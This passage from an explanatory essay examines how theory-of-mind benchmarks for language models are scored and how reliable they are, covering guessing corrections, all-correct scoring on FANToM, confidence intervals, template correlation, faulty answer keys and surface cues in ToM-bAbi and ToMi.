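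Holl-Etten and colleagues also varied the language. On the faux pas test, GPT-4 scored 92% in both English and German. On a test in which it had to explain white lies, threats and ironic remarks, it scored 64% in English and 89% in German. Adults in an earlier study scored 64%, so GPT-4 matched them in English and far outscored them in German. The test used only seven stories, each repeated ten times, so one or two awkward translations could have had a large effect. Still, most people would probably have expected GPT-4 to do better in English, since it was trained mainly on English text.

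### Asking for probabilities

Most of these formats make the model choose one answer. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot asked for probabilities instead, in a study published in *ToM4AI 2026*, the workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). In the story, Alice puts her violin in a blue container, the leftmost of four, and goes outside. Her sister Beth moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four. The model has to give the chance that Alice will look first in each container, as percentages that add up to 100.

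In all three conditions, Alice believes that the violin is in the blue container, but the model is given different information about where Beth moved it. In the first, the model is told only that Beth moved it to "another container". In the second, she put it in the red container, which now stands where the blue one used to be. In the third, she put it in the purple container, which stands somewhere else.

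Susan Birch and Paul Bloom designed the task in 2007 to study the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what you know affect your judgement of what someone else believes. They found that people who knew where the object was gave that container 11 points more than they otherwise would, and a further 15 points if it was also a plausible place for the character to look. On average, people gave the blue container between 59% and 71%. If people had only named the most likely container, many would have said "blue" and got full marks, and the bias would have been much harder to see.

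GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, gave the blue container about 100% in every condition. GPT-4o-mini (2024) gave it between 12% and 35%, mostly spreading the percentages over the places where the violin might be, as if the question were about the violin rather than Alice.

The results for GPT-4o, the larger model from 2024, are harder to interpret. It gave the blue container an average of 43% when it was not told where the violin was and about 77% in the two conditions where it was told, so the extra information helped it, the opposite of the human bias. In the first condition, 70% of its answers made the same mistake as GPT-4o-mini's. In the other two, it usually gave 100% either to the blue container or to whichever container now stood in the blue one's old place, so the 77% average does not describe a typical answer.

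The second kind of answer is plausible, since Alice might go to the left end of the row out of habit. People evidently thought so too, because they did not put all their confidence in the blue container. GPT-5's 100% is perfect by the answer key but differs from what people say. When Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would answer, GPT-5 predicted 80–85% for the blue container, which was closer but still too high.

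### Should wording matter?

One might object that a model that really understood what Juanita believes would give the same answer however anyone asked. Ma and colleagues argue similarly that when a model does well only with particular prompts, its right answers may come from shortcuts. The FANToM team, which found large gaps between types of question about the same conversations, also requires consistency. They write in Ai2's *Does GPT-4 have theory of mind capabilities?* that every model lacked "coherent" theory of mind.

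But people would fail a strict version of this requirement. The choice between "thinks" and "looks for" moved their answers about as much as it moved the median model's, and nobody concludes from this that adults lack theory of mind. It makes more sense to compare how far a change of wording shifts people's answers with how far it shifts a model's.

The endings shift people's and models' answers about equally, but whether Sean saw the book move had a much larger effect on people than on any of the 41 models. Only 14 of the models showed a reliable effect at all. The wording matters less to someone who clearly understands what Sean believes than to a model that is close to guessing, so two test-takers can be equally sensitive to the word "thinks" while only one has understood the story. The leading models of 2026 are well ahead of these 41 and may follow the story much better.

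Human scores also depend on how researchers collect them. In the first study by Trott and colleagues, 1,156 people each read one passage online and typed a word. The researchers excluded 513 of them for failing at least one of two questions about where the object had been at the start and at the end, and 30 more for other reasons. The remaining 613 were right 82.7% of the time, compared with 74.5% for GPT-3. Among everyone who named one of the two locations, including people the researchers had excluded, 73.1% were right, slightly below GPT-3's score.

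The exclusions seem reasonable, since most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither location, which suggests that people weren't paying attention. However, GPT-3 answered both check questions correctly on only 86% of the items, and its score of 74.5% covers all of the items. The gap between people and GPT-3 might have been somewhat different if the researchers had applied the same filter to both.

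For the faux pas question, the comparison is less favourable to the model. People were already right about 90% of the time, so a clearer question could have gained them 10 points at most, while GPT-4 gained about 40. That gain seems to reflect GPT-4's standard of proof more than its ability to work out what Sarah knew.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test any people on the six formats of *ToMChallenges*, so models can't be compared with people on them. Adults seem unlikely to drop from 96% to 34% because a fill-in-the-blank question has become a true-or-false statement, but they might well have trouble with the question that begins after Juanita has opened the bag.

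Stable answers also don't prove that a model reasons as people do. In Yongsatianchot's task, people's answers changed with what they knew, and GPT-5's did not. If ignoring irrelevant information were the test of theory of mind, GPT-5 would do better than the people it was compared with. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) also reports perfect scores for GPT-5 on first-order and second-order Sally–Anne questions and on the strange stories. Rewording questions can lower a perfect score but can't raise it, so researchers who want to compare GPT-5's sensitivity to wording with people's will need questions that it sometimes gets wrong.

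## How answers are turned into a score

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) report in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* that GPT-4o scored 98% on BigToM and 11.1% on FANToM. The two benchmarks use different stories and different scoring rules. The BigToM score is the share of individual two-option questions the model answered correctly, while the FANToM score is the share of question sets in which it answered every question correctly. Guessing would score about 50% on BigToM and close to zero on FANToM, so part of the gap is unrelated to how well the model can reason about other minds.

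### Allowing for guesses

The usual correction for guessing starts from a simple picture of the test-taker. A model works out the answer to some share of the questions, k, and picks an option at random on the rest, with probability c of being right by luck. Its accuracy is then

p = k + (1 − k)c

and solving for k gives

k = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Pure guessing comes out at 0%, and a perfect score stays at 100%.

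The table applies this to five of the best zero-shot scores that Soubki and Rambow collected. Of the two benchmarks not mentioned earlier, SimpleToM consists of short stories with questions about beliefs, behaviour and judgments, and Common-ToM uses real conversations. The ToMBench figures are averages of the English and Chinese versions, so they differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Benchmark | Best model | Options | Model, before and after correction | People, before and after correction |
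|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleToM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 2 | 89.5% → 79% | no score |
| BigToM | GPT-4 (2023) | 2 | 84.5% → 69% | 86% → 72% |
| ToMBench | GPT-4 (2023) | 4 | 74.7% → 66% | 86.1% → 81% |
| Common-ToM | Mistral-7B-Instruct (2023) | 2 | 60.6% → 21% | 80% → 60% |
| Hi-ToM | GPT-4 (2023) | 15 | 58.9% → 56% | no score |

GPT-4 scores 26 points higher on BigToM than on Hi-ToM before the correction and 13 points higher after it. The gap between its BigToM and ToMBench scores shrinks from 10 points to less than 3. The gap between the last two rows changes the most, as two scores of about 60% become 21% and 56%.

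The correction assumes that a model guesses at random among all the options when it doesn't know the answer, but few models do. Suppose GPT-4 could always narrow Hi-ToM's fifteen options down to two, for instance by ignoring containers unrelated to the object. A guess would then be right half the time, and GPT-4's corrected score would be 18% instead of 56%. The true figure could be anywhere in between.

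The correction also doesn't work for a model with a fixed habit. Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper also includes results on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded version of ToMi. GPT-4o averaged 59.5%, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, averaged 64% at its highest effort setting. These averages are similar, but GPT-4o got 80.5% of the true-belief questions and 38.5% of the false-belief questions right, while o3-mini got 28.5% and 99.5%. GPT-4o leans towards the pantry program, and o3-mini is close to the fridge program. No adjustment to the average would show this difference, so researchers need to report the two kinds of question separately.

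It is also easy to use the wrong value of c. Soubki and Rambow list a score of 40% for Flan-T5-XXL, tested in 2023, on the faux pas benchmark FauxPas-EAI, and record two options per question. The 40% counts only stories on which the model answered all four questions correctly. A guesser would do that one time in 16, so c is 1/16 and the corrected score is 36%. Setting c to 50%, the chance of guessing a single question correctly, would give −20% and wrongly suggest that the model did worse than guessing.

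### What all-correct scoring does to 90%

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all five questions in a linked set right 59% of the time (0.9⁵). This all-correct score rises to 77% at 95% accuracy per question, and to 95% at 99% accuracy. All-correct scoring therefore magnifies small improvements in accuracy and small differences between models and people.

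Errors on linked questions are rarely independent, though. A model that misses the sentence in which Sally leaves the kitchen will probably get several questions about her wrong. In the extreme case, a model answers every question wrong on one story in ten and makes no other mistakes, so its per-question score and its all-correct score are both 90%.

Errors can also be spread out. A model that always answers four of the five questions correctly and misses the fifth in half of the stories also averages 90%, but it gets all five right in only 50% of the stories. An accuracy of 90% over five questions is compatible with any all-correct score from 50% to 90%, and the 59% for independent errors is near the bottom of that range.

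### FANToM's linked questions

FANToM is the best-known benchmark built around this kind of score. For the original 2023 version, Kim and colleagues used davinci-003 to write 256 small-talk conversations in which people leave, for instance to get coffee, and come back later. In one, Kailey steps out and the others discuss Linda's golden retriever. The model being tested is given the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed.

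There are six types of question about each piece of missed information. The table shows how GPT-4 did on them in June 2023, without step-by-step reasoning, and how students did on the ones they answered.

| Question type | What the model has to do | GPT-4 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, two options | Choose whether Kailey believes the dog is a golden retriever or does not know its breed | 73.3% | 93.8% |
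| Belief, free text | Answer the same question in its own words | 65.3% | – |
| Answerability, list | List everyone who could correctly answer "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" | 37.8% | 90.6% |
| Answerability, yes or no | Decide this for each character separately | 85.9 | – |
| Information access, list | Read that the dog is a golden retriever, then list everyone who knows this | 36.4% | 90.6% |
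| Information access, yes or no | Decide this for each character separately | 90.3 | – |
| All of these except free text | Get every answer in the set right | 12.3% | 87.5% |

The yes-or-no figures are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error but are roughly comparable to accuracy. If the free-text question counts too, GPT-4's all-correct score falls to 8.2%.

All six question types depend on who was present when the others talked about the dog. Kim and colleagues call it "illusory" theory of mind when a model gets some of these questions right but fails others that need the same reasoning. By this standard, GPT-4's 73.3% on the first question is weak evidence of theory of mind, because a model that had worked out that Kailey missed the conversation would also leave her off the lists.

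### Inconsistency or small errors?

The all-correct rule could merely be magnifying ordinary slips, and FANToM's list questions provide a way to check. A list is right only if the model puts every character on the correct side, so each list is itself a small all-correct test, with an average of 3.8 characters per set. If GPT-4 had sorted characters as accurately as it answered the yes-or-no questions about information access, with independent errors, about 68% of its lists would have been right, but only 36% were.

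So multiplication accounts for the fall from 90 to 68, but not for the rest of the drop. The mistakes also differed by format. In lists, models mostly erred by including people who had missed the information, while with yes-or-no questions they were more likely than in lists to wrongly deny that someone knew it. GPT-4 does seem to have been inconsistent in the sense Kim and colleagues meant, since it could treat the same character as knowing the information in one format but not in the other.

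Another of their measurements is less convincing. They checked how often a model's answers about a given character agreed across the answerability and information-access questions, whether or not they were right. GPT-4's answers agreed only 66.8% of the time. But if a person gave four answers, each with an independent 10% chance of a slip, all four would agree about 66% of the time, and we wouldn't call that person's understanding illusory.

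For models that make few errors, most of the drop under stricter scoring may come from the magnification of small errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple everyday problems, grouped into families of four related prompts. These are not theory-of-mind questions, and most of the remaining errors involved images, but the scoring is similar. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get a whole family right. If errors were independent, models with that accuracy would get all four prompts right between 85% and 92% of the time. The drop is therefore about what small, unrelated errors would produce, and we need not suppose that the models lacked a stable grasp of the problems. Kelly and colleagues care about the stricter score because people who rely on a model need it to work every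 time.

*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* offers a similar account of FANToM, where reasoning models had their clearest advantage. It suggests that the all-correct rule accentuates the unreliability of other models. On this view, reasoning makes a model better at finding an answer it could already reach some of the time. That is plausible, but the reasoning model o3-mini never scored above 1.9% under the all-correct rule, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 11.1%.

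For its own tests, the paper uses a more lenient rule. A correct answer and explanation earn two points, a nearly correct response or a changed answer earns one, and a wrong explanation earns none. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude, with its reasoning switched off, replied that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer, pointing out that Jake had just put the toys there. It earned one point. An all-correct rule would have given it none, and a rule that counted only the final answer would have given it full marks. Half marks seem about right for an ability that shows up only on the second try, though the question "Why?" may have been a hint.

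Consistency does not guarantee understanding either. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, a much smaller model from Google, on part of FANToM and tested it on conversations about other topics. It got both information-access questions right in 54.4% of sets, and everything except the free-text question right in 53.7%. So in nearly every set where it got both information-access questions right, it also got the rest right, leaving aside the free-text question. That makes it far more coherent than GPT-4, but it still made at least one error in nearly half the sets, and it had learned from thousands of similar questions.

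Repeating the identical question several times would separate inconsistency from random slips more cleanly. If a model's answers vary as much between repeats as they do between formats, the all-correct score mostly reflects noise. If the answers are stable within each format but differ between formats, the format itself affects how the model answers.

### The 2026 rerun and its new grader

Scores on FANToM have risen. In 2025, Kim and colleagues tested models on a sample of 64 conversations. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, answered every question correctly in 40.7% of sets, compared with 26.6% for GPT-4 two years earlier. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got 37.9%.

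In 2026, Lukas Frei reran the benchmark on 174 of its 870 question sets, chosen to keep the original mix of conversation lengths and question types. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 67.4% of the sets fully right, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. Frei compares these scores with GPT-4's 12.3%. Newer models often reason before they answer, even when they aren't told to, so the 26.6% may be a fairer baseline.

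The pattern across question types has not changed much. The newer models do far better when they choose between two statements about a belief than when they have to list everyone who knows something, and on the lists they are still clearly behind the students. Some of their mistakes are the old ones. In one conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel arrives only afterwards, but Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew about it. Others come from caution. GPT-5.5 tended to leave people off a list unless the conversation stated outright what they had learned, even if they had plainly heard the relevant remark. One missing name makes the list wrong, and a wrong list fails the set. (A few failures are the fault of the answer key.)

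Frei also replaced the grader. The original program searched the yes-or-no answers for set phrases such as "knows" or "doesn't know". A reply like "Kailey is unaware of that" contains none of them, so the program would not have recognised it as a "no".

For free-text answers, the program turned the reply and the two possible answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and checked which answer the reply was closer to. Kim and colleagues warned that nonsense, such as a string of characters' names, could land closer to the right answer by accident. Their results suggest that this was a problem. With step-by-step reasoning, Falcon Instruct 40B, an open model from 2023, scored 72.1% on this measure, ahead of GPT-4's 66.7%. When it had to choose between the same two answers, it scored 51.7%, which is about chance. Kim and colleagues had included word overlap as a second measure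 because of this risk, and Falcon's free-text replies shared few words with the correct answer.

Frei used a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, to judge the answers instead. It should handle unexpected wording better, so some of the rise since 2023 may come from fairer marking. But Frei changed the models and the grader together, so we can't tell how much. The effect on the comparison with 12.3% is probably modest, because that figure leaves out the free-text answers, which were the hardest to mark. Running the new grader on GPT-4's old answers would show how much the change of grader matters. Having people mark a sample would also help, since a language model that judges answers about beliefs can misjudge who knows what, just like the models it is marking.

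### Who the people were

The human score of 87.5%, which GPT-5.5 has yet to reach, comes from 11 volunteer graduate students in computer science who answered 32 question sets in 2023. They got 28 sets fully right. With so few sets, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 95%.

The students also took an easier test, answering only three of the six question types: the two-option belief question and the two lists. Kim and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions because they considered them redundant for someone who had already made the lists. But those questions are redundant only if people answer consistently, which is what the all-correct score measures.

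Another, less obvious difference is that a model got each question separately, along with the conversation, while a single student answered all the questions in a set and could presumably remember the previous answer when writing the next. The students' errors were bunched together, with all eight in just four sets. If the errors had been independent, the students' all-correct score would have been about 77%.

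The GPT-4 of 2023 would have scored well below the students even on their three questions, because it got only 36.4% of the information-access lists right and could not have scored higher than that. The scoring differences matter more for GPT-5.5. A model that got each of five question types right 92.4% of the time, with independent errors, would have an all-correct score of 67.4%. The students averaged 91.7% on their three questions. In principle, the whole 20-point gap could come from the number of questions and the way errors cluster. Frei's results by question type suggest that it doesn't, because the models also did worse than the students on the lists. But the gap in ability may well be smaller than 20 points.

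The human score for FauxPas-EAI, 82%, comes from a 1999 study of children aged 9 to 11, so scoring higher doesn't show that a model outperforms adults.

The choice of questions can raise the human score. When Kim and colleagues used BigToM in 2025, they had 510 people online answer a sample of 600 items again, because some stories were incoherent and some answers were wrong. They kept the 249 items on which more than 90% of respondents agreed. This sensibly removes bad questions, but it also removes fair questions that people find hard, such as whether someone's behaviour shows that they missed an event. GPT-4o scored 98% on these filtered items, so its score is not comparable with GPT-4's 2023 scores on the full benchmark.

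Four of the 16 benchmarks in Soubki and Rambow's survey have no human score: Hi-ToM, SimpleToM, ExploreToM and the altered false-belief stories by Shapira and colleagues. Soubki and Rambow guessed from similar tasks that models had outperformed people on SimpleToM but not on the other three. The guess for Hi-ToM is especially uncertain because its hardest questions involve four nested beliefs, which many adults would lose track of in a single reading. GPT-4's 58.9% could be far below an ordinary adult's score or fairly close to it.

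## Few, repetitive and faulty questions

If Kosinski had written 40 other stories of the same kind, GPT-4 would probably have scored something other than 75%. With more stories, a score depends less on which ones the researchers chose, but only if the stories differ enough from one another and the answer key is right.

### How precise is a score of 75%?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from all the questions that researchers could have asked. The standard error measures how much the score would vary from one draw to another. If the draws are independent, it is

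SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of questions. For 75% on 40 tasks, this gives 6.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from 62% to 88%.

With few questions, such intervals are too narrow, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations with 100 questions, only 92.5% of the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value. The formula breaks down altogether for a perfect score, such as the one GPT-5 got on the seven strange stories in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. The interval would run from 100% to 100%, as if GPT-5 could not possibly get an eighth story wrong. One of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend is the Wilson interval:

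(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For seven right answers out of seven, the Wilson interval runs from 65% to 100%. The table gives these intervals for a score of 75% on tests of different sizes, most of which Soubki and Rambow list.

| Questions | Test of that size | 95% interval for a score of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Kosinski's tasks | 60–86% |
| 70 | Street and colleagues' mental-state statements | 64–84% |
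| 105 | The tests used by Strachan's team | 66–82% |
| 2,470 | ToMBench | 73–77% |
| 10,317 | FANToM | 74–76% |

The interval for a difference between two models is even wider. Suppose one model scores 75% on 40 tasks and another scores 85%. The standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or 8.9 points, so the interval for the second model's lead runs from −7 to 27 points. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because the same questions are often hard for both. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to between −2 and 22 points, which still includes zero.

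Repeating questions is a poor substitute for writing new ones. Repetition averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck involved in choosing the questions. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, even unlimited repetition removes only two-thirds of the variance in the score. Ten runs through seven stories are therefore much less informative than one run through 70 stories.

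These intervals also assume that the questions were drawn at random, which is rarely true. They don't account for bias in how questions were chosen, such as a test writer's preference for stories about boxes and baskets. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, covering many abilities besides theory of mind. Only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their questions, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

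### Many questions from few stories

Suppose that researchers turn one Sally–Anne template into 20 questions by changing the names and objects. A model that misreads the template will probably get most of the 20 wrong, so they are less informative than 20 questions about unrelated stories. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same template. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions that would be equally precise. If 1,000 questions come from 50 templates and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the test is only as precise as one with about 95 independent questions.

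Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ on real benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for school maths problems made from templates, but only about 0.04 for programming tasks grouped by software project. On the maths problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw to another when each of 100 problems came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from only ten templates. Qiu did not test theory-of-mind questions, but Sally–Anne stories with new names and objects seem much closer to the maths problems than to the programming tasks.

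The 192 passages by Trott and colleagues consist of 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. GPT-3 scored 74.5% on them. The margin of error depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent passages | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 192 | ±6 points |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 77 | ±10 points |
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 35 | ±14 points |
| 0.74 | 12.1 | 16 | ±21 points |

The true value of ρ may be low here, because the 16 versions of each scenario differ in more than names. The character sees the object move in only half of them. The pantry program would get eight versions right in every scenario, so it would score 50% whichever scenarios the researchers chose. For that program, ρ is slightly negative and the design effect is zero. Researchers therefore need to measure ρ for each model rather than assume a value.

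When *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested whether models responded to what the character had seen, it allowed the size of this effect to vary between items. This guards against mistaking a quirk of a few scenarios for a general pattern. It doesn't make the raw accuracy figures more precise, and 12 scenarios are too few to estimate their precision well. In Qiu's maths example with ten templates, a standard method that resamples whole templates produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 85% of the time.

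Researchers also reuse each other's stories. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses the same 192 passages, so if its results agree with the earlier ones, that doesn't show that they hold beyond the original 12 scenarios. *OmniToM* (2026) adds 22,343 labelled beliefs to 895 stories from ToMBench, about 25 per story. The labels allow more thorough testing on each story, but they don't add new stories.

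### Who writes the questions

Of the 16 benchmarks in Soubki and Rambow's survey, researchers wrote six by hand and generated six with language models. One uses templates, two use natural conversations, and one relies on paid online workers. The handwritten benchmarks have a median of 144 questions, compared with about 4,200 for those generated by language models.

Researchers who write stories by hand can think about each one, but the work is slow, so they usually write few questions. A template can produce thousands of questions, and a program can work out the answers, but the stories have little variety. To add variety, ParaphrasedToMi used GPT-3 to reword ToMi's templates, which varied the language but not the situations. Natural conversations are more varied, but researchers can't easily get a matching conversation in which one person stays in the room instead of leaving.

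Language models can produce many different stories cheaply, but some researchers worry that these stories have a limited vocabulary and repeat the same patterns. Soubki and Rambow saw no sign that models' scores depended strongly on whether people or language models had written the questions. However, they compared only 16 benchmarks, which differ in many other ways, so the result isn't conclusive.

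A benchmark written by a language model may also lack the questions that the model can't write. For CogToM, Tong and colleagues wrote examples of each task and had GPT-5.1 produce more, but this failed for two of the 46 tasks. In one, about what people infer from words such as "some", GPT-5.1 wrote suitable stories but chose unsuitable numbers, so an expert had to revise the numbers in each story. In the other, about how a scene looks from another person's position, GPT-5.1 couldn't produce new items with the right structure. The researchers instead used a script to swap the nouns in five groups of examples, which gave them 300 questions.

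CogToM's perception category contains only one other task, with 200 questions. So more than half of the questions behind the very low perception scores come from five groups of examples. Models did fail these questions, but this is weaker evidence that they are bad at perception in general than a count of 500 questions suggests.

### Wrong and disputable answers

In one FANToM conversation, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. After Elena leaves, Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she was absent when he described it. In the 2026 rerun, a model answered that Collin thinks Nina does know, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That reading is reasonable and perhaps better than the key's. The language model that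 wrote the conversation probably mixed up the names, but the key doesn't account for this. Under FANToM's all-correct rule, a model that gets one such question wrong fails the whole set.

The number of faulty questions in BigToM is harder to determine. In 2025, Kim and colleagues applied a 90% agreement rule that removed more than half of their sample without correcting any of it. Each question had about 13 respondents, so two dissenters were enough to remove it. Even if every question had been sound, the rule would have removed about 38% of the questions if each respondent had a 10% chance of answering wrongly. It also removed some types of question more than others. Average agreement was 94% on what a character believes after missing an event, but 69% on what such a character will do next.

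The checks on CogToM help separate wrong answers from disputable ones. Two trained annotators answered each question that GPT-5.1 had written, and another expert settled the problem cases. On a task about persuasion, the annotators always agreed, but GPT-5.1's answer was wrong for 17% of the questions. On second-order false beliefs, the annotators agreed only 72% of the time, and the expert judged 11% of the questions defective. The defect rate for individual tasks ranged from zero to 28%. Tong and colleagues revised or discarded the defective questions, so these figures apply to GPT-5.1's unchecked questions, not to the finished benchmark.

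They also changed some of the original psychological tasks. They revised the logic of the "double bluff" stories, in which someone tells the truth expecting not to be believed, and turned a task about unusual emotions into one about false beliefs. These changes may be improvements, but a score on the new version is not comparable with a score on an older test of the same name.

Some questions may have no single right answer. In *Jev-ToM* (2026), three annotators re-answered 249 questions from existing benchmarks. For 219, at least two annotators agreed, and their answer always matched the benchmark's answer key. The other 30, or 12%, had no majority answer. The questions came from a set already answered correctly at an earlier stage, so wrong keys are probably rarer among them than in the benchmarks as a whole.

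Even a small error rate in the answer key can matter when models are close to a perfect score. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and the key is wrong on ten of them, or 5%. A model that answers all 200 correctly gets 190 marks. Another model gets ten of the sound questions wrong, and its wrong answers to the ten faulty questions match the key. It also gets 190 marks, although only 90% of its answers are correct. A 5% error rate can therefore hide a true difference of up to 10 percentage points, and the worse model would rank first if it made one fewer mistake on the sound questions.

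That is the extreme case. If the worse model matched the key on only half of the faulty questions, it would gain 2.5 points on the better one, still enough to reverse a close ranking. If both models matched the faulty key equally often, the order wouldn't change. A model seems most likely to share the key's mistakes when it helped to write the key, as GPT-5.1 did for CogToM. GPT-5.1 probably gained little from this, since people checked the answers and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B did about as well.

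### Which disagreements could be luck?

Several apparent ties between models and people are too imprecise to show that the two are equally good. GPT-4 judged 89% of Street and colleagues' 70 mental-state statements correctly, just under two percentage points below people, but the confidence interval for its score runs from 79% to 94%. The uncertainty may be even greater because the statements come from only seven stories.

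Luck could also account for some differences within a study. GPT-4 solved 90% of Kosinski's 20 unexpected-contents tasks and 60% of the 20 unexpected-transfer tasks. If the two kinds of task were equally hard, a gap at least that large would turn up about 6% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. In the 2026 rerun of FANToM, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on 174 question sets, with a confidence interval from 60% to 74%, so its lead over the other models that scored above 60% is uncertain.

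Sampling error is too small to explain the larger disagreements. On ToMBench, GPT-4 scored ten points below people. The margin of error for its score on 2,470 questions is about 2 points, and even a design effect of 10 would raise it only to about 5. On BigToM, GPT-4 scored 97% when inferring a character's belief from what the character saw, but 40% when inferring it from what the character did. With 200 stories for each type of question, the intervals are 94–99% and 33–47%.

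The choice of stories also cannot explain why GPT-3.5-turbo's score in *ToMChallenges* fell from 96% to 34% when the answer format changed, because the stories stayed the same. Nor does it explain why GPT-4's all-correct score on FANToM fell from 26.6% to 14.8% between June and October 2023, since the questions were the same. Random variation in GPT-4's answers could have contributed, but it is very unlikely to account for a drop of nearly 12 points across 870 question sets.

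## Clues in the text and stories seen in training

A larger benchmark gives a more precise score, but the score can still overstate how well a model works out what people believe. The model may choose the right container because of a surface cue, a pattern in the wording that reveals the answer without any reasoning about minds. Its training data may also have contained the test stories or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination.

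### Answering by counting sentences

The kitchen stories by Nematzadeh and colleagues belong to a benchmark that later researchers call ToM-bAbi. Each version of the story follows a fixed template. Here is a false-belief story in the same form:

> Ben entered the attic. Mia entered the attic. The hat is in the trunk. Mia exited the attic. Ben moved the hat to the drawer.

It has five sentences. The true-belief version leaves out "Mia exited the attic" and has four. The second-order version has seven, because Ben then leaves and Mia comes back. A program could answer every belief question by counting the sentences:

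| Sentences in the story | Where will Mia look? | Where does Ben think Mia will look? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | drawer | drawer |
| 5 | trunk | trunk |
| 7 | drawer | trunk |

The program doesn't need to know what "exited" means, or even that Mia is a person.

Nematzadeh and colleagues tested how much their networks relied on the template by inserting irrelevant sentences at random, with a 10% chance before each sentence. On the easier version of the benchmark, which presents one story at a time, the best run of each of the four networks had scored 100%. With the extra sentences, these scores fell to between 88% and 96%. The sentence-counting program would score about 87% if it guessed whenever the count was unfamiliar and still got the memory and reality questions right. Most of the networks had probably learned something more robust than counting, but the irrelevant sentences still affected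 all four.

The harder version runs several stories together. One network's score on its worst type of question in this version rose from 5% to 97.5% when the researchers shrank its memory from 50 sentences to 10. The score rose because the smaller memory excluded most of the earlier stories, which had interfered with the network's answers, and not because the network had become any better at reasoning about Sally.

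### ToMi and its faults

In 2019, Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel published ToMi as a replacement. They added irrelevant sentences and characters, varied the order of events, and used an all-correct score. These changes prevent models from answering by counting sentences, but ToMi still has only six kinds of sentence, each with set phrasing, and a limited number of ways to arrange them.

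Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*, showed that a model could learn these arrangements too. They fine-tuned Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, on 6,000 ToMi examples, after which it scored 98.5% on ToMi. Then they tested it on three new kinds of story that used only events of the types found in ToMi. The table shows the results, along with those for Curie without fine-tuning and for GPT-4 in 2023.

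| New story | Curie, untrained | Curie, trained on ToMi | GPT-4, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false-belief stories joined together | 37% | 51% | 58% |
| Three characters who see different parts of the events | 39% | 68% | 62% |
| One object that moves through four containers | 57% | 32% | 97% |

Curie did far worse on all three than on ToMi. The first two rows are inconclusive, because GPT-4 also did poorly on those stories and training on ToMi did improve Curie's scores on them. The third row is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 did well on those stories, yet training on ToMi lowered Curie's scores on them.

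A likely reason is that the object in a ToMi story moves only once, so the right answer is always either the first place or the last. In the four-container story, one character leaves after the first move, and the object then moves twice more. The right answer to three of the four belief questions is the second container. A model that had only learned to choose between the first place and the last would get at most 25% of the questions right, not far below Curie's 32%.

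The trained model also depended on ToMi's exact phrasing. When the researchers reworded the sentences to make ParaphrasedToMi, the model's accuracy on false-belief questions fell by 40 points on average, though it still did well on the other questions.

ToMi also contains clues that mislead people. In one story, Ethan sees an object in a basket in the front yard and then goes to the kitchen. Oliver, who is still in the yard, moves the object to another container. According to the answer key, Ethan thinks the object is in the basket. In a study of 20 people, Sclar and colleagues found that 80% agreed with the key when the object was a hat and the new container was a box, but only 20% agreed when the object was an apple and the new container was a pantry, presumably because pantries are usually in or near kitchens, where Ethan would have noticed the apple. A model trained on ToMi learns that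 the nouns don't matter, so it could outscore people on this question by ignoring where pantries usually are.

### What small models can learn

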